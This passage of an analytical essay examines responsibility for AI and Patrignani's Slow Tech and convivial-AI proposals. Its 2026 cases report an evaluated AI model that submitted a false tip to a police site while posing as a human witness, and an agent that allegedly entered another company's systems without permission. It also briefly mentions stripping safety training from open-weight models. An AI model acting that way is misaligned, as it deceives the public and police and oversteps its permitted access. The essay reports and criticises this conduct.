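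The best-known objection to making people answer for autonomous systems is that sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Coeckelbergh explains that philosophers since Aristotle have usually held people responsible only for acts they controlled and understood. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of machines that learn meet neither condition, because they can't predict what the machines will do. He called the result a responsibility gap.

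Coeckelbergh adds that large systems involve "many hands" and "many things", such as sensors and programs that different companies made years apart. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, attributes the responsibility gap partly to the distance between designers and outcomes and partly to large teams, which dilute each member's agency. These problems are older than machine learning. MCAS did not use it, and a jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged over the system.

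How serious the gap is depends on why people want somebody to answer. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, mention justice and compensation for victims, and guidance for policy and engineering. Compensation doesn't require a guilty person, because under strict liability a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if no employee was careless. Legislators can extend this to software that learns, and a company that can't predict how its product will behave can still insure it. The gap is then mostly a problem of blame, which isn't trivial, since many relatives of the 737 MAX victims wanted a trial and opposed the government's settlements with Boeing.

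Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility also means owing an explanation to the people a decision affects, who can demand one even if no single person caused the harm. This gives the IEEE's accountability principle a better basis than engineering practice does, since the principle's "unambiguous rationale" has to make sense to the customer or patient as well as to the programmer.

### Sharing responsibility with machines

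Some philosophers would fill the gap by giving machines a share of the responsibility. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, follow the American philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On this view, a machine doesn't need free will to fill the role. People would be responsible for designing, supervising and updating the machine, and the machine for carrying out its tasks ethically. Their example is a trading program, proposed by Basti and the physicist Giuseppe Vitiello, that would learn to maximise profit subject to ethical conditions, such as conditions on where the money comes from. It would check each decision against rules of obligation and permission before acting. Because people are too slow to supervise such programs, other programs might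 monitor them.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reply that responsibility requires a being that can recognise an act as its own. Punishing a machine would send no message, because nobody would regard the fault as the machine's. They also warn that blaming machines could let people escape responsibility. The authorities can still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, much as courts confine dangerous offenders who are too ill to be guilty. Verdicchio and Perin place the duties on the people who design, manufacture, market and use AI. Their position is very close to Patrignani's, but they argue it more fully.

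Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues also leave "ultimate responsibility" with humans, so they disagree with Patrignani less than it first appears. The difference would matter in practice if a court deducted the machine's share of the fault from the damages. If a judge assigned 30% of the fault to software, which owns nothing, a victim with losses of €100,000 would receive only €70,000. Patrignani's view avoids this result. An engineer who agrees with him could still build in ethical conditions and automatic monitors, because these technical proposals don't depend on the machine being responsible.

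### Supervisors who agree with the machine

A stronger objection is that the person who is supposed to stay in charge may defer to the system. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could all see the images and were free to disagree with the suggestions. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

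People have even less reason to slow down in war. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent about 20 seconds on each human target that a system named Lavender proposed in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they approved strikes without really choosing them.

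The supervisor may also take the blame for other people's decisions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists those who might be responsible, including the programmers, Uber, the person in the car and the state. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about inattentive drivers and Arizona for weak oversight. Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame in a crash as the front of a car absorbs the impact.

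Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts important decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". Verdicchio and Perin call for meaningful human control, in which people have the final say and can therefore fairly be held responsible for the result. To have that control, a supervisor needs time, information and an employer who will accept disagreement. Patrignani requires AI to support human choices but doesn't include these conditions, although the 737 MAX shows why he should.

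### Two cases from 2026

Two American cases came after both lectures, so applying Patrignani's position to them tests it rather than reporting his views. The first is a medical pilot in Utah. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the system issues them, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

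The pilot does well at identifying who is responsible, since the company, the reviewing physicians and the state all have known roles. It does worse by Pasquale's first law as it goes on, because the program starts by assisting a physician and ends by largely replacing one. However, the short list limits the damage a mistake could do, and the case for leaving the choice to a human is weaker for acne cream than for a prison sentence.

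A more serious problem is that the early stages might not reveal a bad program. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of no such mistake among the first 100 patients. Over 500 patients the chance would be less than 1%, so the second stage is much more informative, but by then patients receive their prescriptions before a physician has looked at them. Both figures also assume that the physician notices every mistake, which the mammogram study gives good reason to doubt. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the program's proposal, so that agreement between the two would be evidence that the program works.

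In the second case, which had no supervisor, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

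It is hard to find a responsibility gap here. Anthropic designed the model, chose the task, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so responsibility isn't spread across several companies. It could not have predicted this tip, but it could have foreseen that a program told to try things out on random pages might submit a form. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and judges the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic had found to be minimal. That seems a fair description of the result, but the harm stayed small because of a spam label, which Anthropic didn't control.

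The tip also broke two of Pasquale's laws by imitating a human witness and not indicating who had created or controlled the sender. The police learned the truth only because Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and nine days after the company discovered it. Hutchinson quotes the police statement calling the delay "unacceptable". If the model had identified itself in the form, the police could have called Anthropic the next morning.

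Anthropic has answered for the tip in some ways. It published its account and notified the agencies concerned. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely (Associated Press, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*). But the company investigated itself and chose when to disclose the result. In another case from that summer, an OpenAI agent allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission during a security test. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit. Both sides assume that the defendant is the company, not the agent.

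## Slow Tech applied to AI: centralised and convivial systems

In Milan in 2019, Patrignani asked how socially responsible companies could use Slow Tech to guide their innovation. In Genoa six years later, he asked whether people could have AI without the largest companies. He holds that centralised AI controlled by Big Tech is socially, ethically and environmentally unsustainable, and that it has become a technology of domination and the main instrument of war in this century. He proposes convivial AI as an alternative, a set of digital tools that people control and use to work better.

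### Wealth, labour and war

To show how concentrated the industry is, Patrignani compares the ten most valuable companies in the world with the Italian economy. On 6 December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia was worth $4.4 trillion, almost twice Italy's gross domestic product of $2.3 trillion. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's size, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures one year's production. Investment is a better measure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and that five of them now invest more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production. Hardly any university or public body could invest on that scale.

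Patrignani calls the hidden labour behind AI "humans as a service". His main figure is the 49,000 people who labelled the ImageNet pictures, but this number is little evidence of their working conditions. At the rate he gives, 50 pictures a minute, each person's share of the finished collection would have taken about six minutes, although they also sorted through many pictures that the researchers discarded. *Time* magazine found stronger evidence in 2023, when it reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

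The military charge rests partly on an article from the University of Pisa's peace studies centre about Big Tech's role in Gaza. "Main instrument" is too strong, since shells, bombs and drones do most of the killing in today's wars and AI mostly helps armies choose targets. Centralisation also has an advantage here, because a company can cut off an army that uses its servers, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that an army has already downloaded. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had adapted Llama, a model Meta had released for anyone to download.

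### How much electricity data centres use

Patrignani's slides put the electricity use of the world's data centres at 536 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and 1,065 TWh in 2030. Both figures are forecasts that the consultancy Deloitte published in late 2024. The IEA has since estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, so Patrignani's figures are 11% and 12% higher, which is a small difference for a forecast.

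The forecast of a fifth of the world's electricity, which Patrignani and Whitehouse repeated in 2019, was much less accurate. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The actual share was therefore 485 TWh, or 1.7%. A fifth would have been 5,720 TWh, nearly twelve times as much.

The forecast is also far too high by other estimates of the share. The IEA's own estimate is 1.5%. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report a much higher estimate of 788 TWh from the Energy Institute, a professional body. That is 2.8% of the IEA's world total, which would still make the forecast seven times too high.

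Patrignani and Whitehouse relied on two news articles from 2017. Climate Home News' *'Tsunami of data' could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025* said the whole communications industry "could" use 20%. A headline in the magazine *Data Economy* said data centres "will" use a fifth, and the pair repeated this more definite claim. Patrignani submitted the paper in the same month he warned his Milan audience against treating forecasts as predictions.

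Forecasts of this kind have failed before. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025) discusses this one alongside a slogan from the turn of the century, "Dig more coal, PCs are coming". Forecasters tend to extrapolate the growth in computing and underestimate the gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

We can't judge whether AI is sustainable from a 1.7% share alone. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The load is also uneven. Deloitte notes that data centres already use a fifth of Ireland's electricity, so the forecast that failed for the world is about right for that country. But the IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or about 3,600 TWh, if industry and governments remove the barriers to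 adopting them. Patrignani's environmental charge is therefore strongest for places where data centres cluster and for uses of AI that save no energy.

### Does AI pay?

In a slide titled "2025: no results to be seen", Patrignani cites a newspaper headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI projects produce no value. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops networks of AI agents. They reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences. They counted a tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

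The 95% applies only to tools built for a particular business task. About 60% of the organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had succeeded with one. Most of the 95% had never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had, one in four succeeded. About 40% of organisations reported successfully introducing general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers relied more on what people told them than on company accounts. They also recommended the kind of systems NANDA develops, which gave them an interest in existing ones failing.

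Evidence from 2026 suggests modest productivity gains from AI. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that over 80% of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues compared more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. The IEA also sees initial signs of gains in some sectors. *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a Bank of Italy paper, reports that 27% of Italian firms with at least 20 staff used AI in 2025 and 32% in early 2026. Firms wouldn't keep adopting AI if they all found it useless, though some may be following fashion.

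The charge of poor returns is also hard to reconcile with another slide, where Patrignani asks whether white-collar workers are the next to lose their jobs. Both worries can be right only if companies dismiss people in expectation of gains that never arrive, or if the gains come later.

### What makes a technology convivial

The term "convivial" comes from Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, although Patrignani's slides do not name him. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich used it for tools that people can easily use for purposes they choose. He did not want to return to primitive tools, and he counted the telephone as convivial because callers can say what they like to whomever they like. He thought car use had grown past the right scale because a city built around cars forces even people who would rather walk to depend on them.

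Patrignani's four criteria for convivial technology are that it is open, community-based, decentralised and interoperable. He illustrates them mainly with alternatives to well-known services, such as OpenStreetMap for Google Maps and Moodle for Google Classroom. Judging by these examples, people can inspect and change an open technology, and its users help develop or run a community-based one. No single owner controls a decentralised technology, and an interoperable one can exchange data with other systems, as email providers do. The criteria seem to be aims more than conditions, because Patrignani also includes Signal, a messaging service that publishes its code but runs on central servers and doesn't exchange messages with rival services.

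In 1973 Illich called telephones convivial because of what callers could do with them, even though a monopoly ran them in most countries. Patrignani also cares who owns the system. By Illich's test, a commercial chatbot might do fairly well, since people can ask it almost anything. Patrignani could reply that the company can record the conversation, change the model overnight or raise the price.

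The four criteria don't cover energy or wages. A community could run an open model on wasteful machines assembled by badly paid workers, so convivial AI would still have to pass the tests for clean and fair technology. Patrignani illustrates those tests with two devices designed for repair, the Fairphone and the Framework laptop.

### From Māori speech to electric motors

Patrignani's best example is Kaituhi, which transcribes spoken Māori. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, developed it, though Patrignani credits a group of Māori women. In 2018 the broadcaster asked the public to read sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku Media used the recordings to train a speech recognition program. The broadcaster controls the recordings and lets others use them only on terms that benefit Māori.

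This protects the community, but it also means the data are not open. If Te Hiku Media had published the recordings, any large company could have built a Māori product from them and sold it back to the speakers. "Open" and "community-based" can therefore conflict, and Patrignani offers no rule for choosing between them. He sides with the community in this case, since he praises the project for keeping its data away from Big Tech.

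Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is more open than models for which companies release only the weights, the numbers set during training, as many do. When the Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, it also published the training data and methods, so outsiders can check what went into the model. Apertus is publicly owned and decentralised in use, but its production was as centralised as a company's, because the team trained it on one of the largest supercomputers in the world.

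Patrignani also recommends models that run on a laptop. The main limit is memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, but the model loses some accuracy. The user's questions never leave the machine, and the model stays the same until the user replaces it.

The smallest systems in the lecture monitor electric motors. The fixed part of a motor contains coils of insulated wire. If the insulation between neighbouring turns fails, a short circuit heats the coil until it burns out. A program can convert the motor's signals into spectrograms, pictures of how strong each frequency is over time, and learn from them to tell damaged motors from healthy ones. A cheap, low-power device beside the motor can do this. The task has a clear right answer, so it is a decision in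 Weizenbaum's sense, and automating it takes no choice away from anyone.

Openness doesn't prevent concentration, however. Patrignani cites Arduino, which makes small open-source circuit boards and started in Ivrea, Olivetti's home town, as an example of "small is beautiful". But the news articles on his slide report that the American chip company Qualcomm was buying it.

EuroStack works at the opposite scale. Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone proposed it in 2025 as a European alternative to Big Tech at every level, from raw materials and chips to cloud services and AI. They estimated that it would cost €300 billion over ten years. The yearly average is less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025. The plan favours open standards, which fits Patrignani's criteria. But its main aim is European independence, and building a giant data centre in Europe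 would not make it more convivial.

### A school chooses a chatbot

In Genoa, Patrignani suggested an exercise for schools. Pupils read Asimov, write a short story based on his three laws of robotics and ask a chatbot to write one too. They then compare the two stories and consider how to improve their own. Patrignani names Gemini and ChatGPT, which run in their owners' data centres, so the exercise depends on the kind of AI he calls unsustainable. A school could use a local model instead.

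Suppose a school's 600 pupils each ask an AI model five questions a day for 200 days, or 600,000 questions a year. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text question to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, which would come to 144 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year for the school. If a laptop draws an extra 30 watts for 30 seconds to answer a question, it uses 0.25 watt-hours, so the yearly total would be almost the same. A new server that draws 100 watts all year would use 876 kWh, about six times as much, and would also have to be manufactured. These figures exclude the energy used to train the models.

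Energy use depends more on the kind of question than on where the model runs. The IEA reports that tasks such as making videos can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. If one question in 100 took 1,000 times as much energy, the school's total energy use would rise elevenfold.

The table shows scores for both options from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The scores are illustrative because Patrignani provides no scale. The local model is the small version of Apertus.

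| Criterion | Hosted chatbot | Local open model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2: better answers and little upkeep, but pupils' writing leaves the school | 2: pupils' writing stays in the school, but answers are weaker and staff must maintain the system |
| Clean | 2: efficient for text, but makes heavier uses easy | 2 on laptops the school already owns; 1 on a new server |
| Fair | 1: little information about whose work went into it | 2: published training data, but no better evidence about the workers who made the hardware |

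The local model scores 6 to the hosted chatbot's 5 on existing laptops, and the two tie if it runs on a new server. The task is a better guide than these totals, which give the three criteria equal weight without any justification in Slow Tech. The weaker local model is good enough for the Asimov exercise, because pupils are looking for faults in its story, and it keeps their writing, which can be personal, on the school's own machines. Wrong answers would do more harm to a pupil who needs reliable help with chemistry, so the hosted chatbot is the better choice there if the contract forbids the company to train on pupils' data. The school could reasonably use both.

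### Capability, misuse and oversight

Weaker performance is often temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that can run on a single consumer graphics card match the best models of about a year earlier. A school rarely needs a more capable model and a motor monitor never does, but a hospital might if a year's progress meant fewer missed tumours.

Dependence on large companies is harder to escape. Most of the strongest open models come from companies that can afford to train them, such as Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China. If these companies stopped releasing new models, users could keep the old ones but would fall further behind. Convivial AI therefore needs public money for training, as with Apertus, or must keep to tasks that small models do well.

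Open weights also make misuse easier. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. A company that hosts its model can watch for dangerous requests and block a user, but it can do neither once it releases the weights. However, outside researchers can examine an open model for faults, and no company can cut off the people who use it.

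How much this risk matters depends on what the model can do. A stolen motor monitor is harmless, and a small chatbot adds little to what a criminal can find in a library. The risk would be serious with a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power station, because its developer couldn't correct a mistake after releasing it. Patrignani lists openness as a virtue without limiting it for dangerous models. His other principles give him a reason to do so, since the EU guidelines he quotes in Genoa require AI systems not to cause harm.

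Decentralised systems are also harder to oversee. A regulator can inspect five large companies but not 100,000 altered copies of a model. A school that runs its own model becomes responsible for filtering, updates and complaints, and many schools would handle these badly. Regulators can still concentrate on the developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. For the larger Apertus model, this gives 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold.

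### Slow Tech and the pace of AI

Several other projects use the name "slow AI". Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Slow AI* describes a short manifesto by Jeremy Crampton of Newcastle University, "Think. Resist. Act Local." Crampton wants people to ask whether AI is the best solution, resist the rhetoric around it and develop it with local communities. His position is close to Patrignani's but lacks the concern for repair and supply chains. Patrignani points to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded to do research independent of Big Tech. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru started it in 2021, a year after Google dismissed her.

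Artists and sociologists use the phrase "Slow AI" differently. ARIAS Amsterdam's *Slow AI Symposium* is part of a project that uses workshops with physical materials to address the colonial and extractive history of AI. Armin and Fernández Mora (2024), in *Slow AI*, treat slowness as a way of being that encourages critical thinking and shared knowledge. Kozlowska (2021), in *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed*, draws on the sociologist John Tomlinson's work on how people experience time. Slow Tech is meant to help engineers choose between designs, and these works offer little help with that.

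Calls to pace frontier AI (the most capable models) are about literal speed. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about AI systems taking over the work of building better ones. Patrignani's lecture came seven months earlier and contains no proposal on the subject, so it doesn't show whether he would support the letter.

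The two programmes are independent. A government could slow the leading laboratories for a year without making AI any less centralised, and a village could run an open model without affecting those laboratories. The programmes would conflict if many groups gained the means to train powerful models, because a slowdown is easier to verify when only a few companies can train them. But most of what Patrignani recommends, such as a Māori transcription program or a motor monitor, could continue through a slowdown at the frontier.
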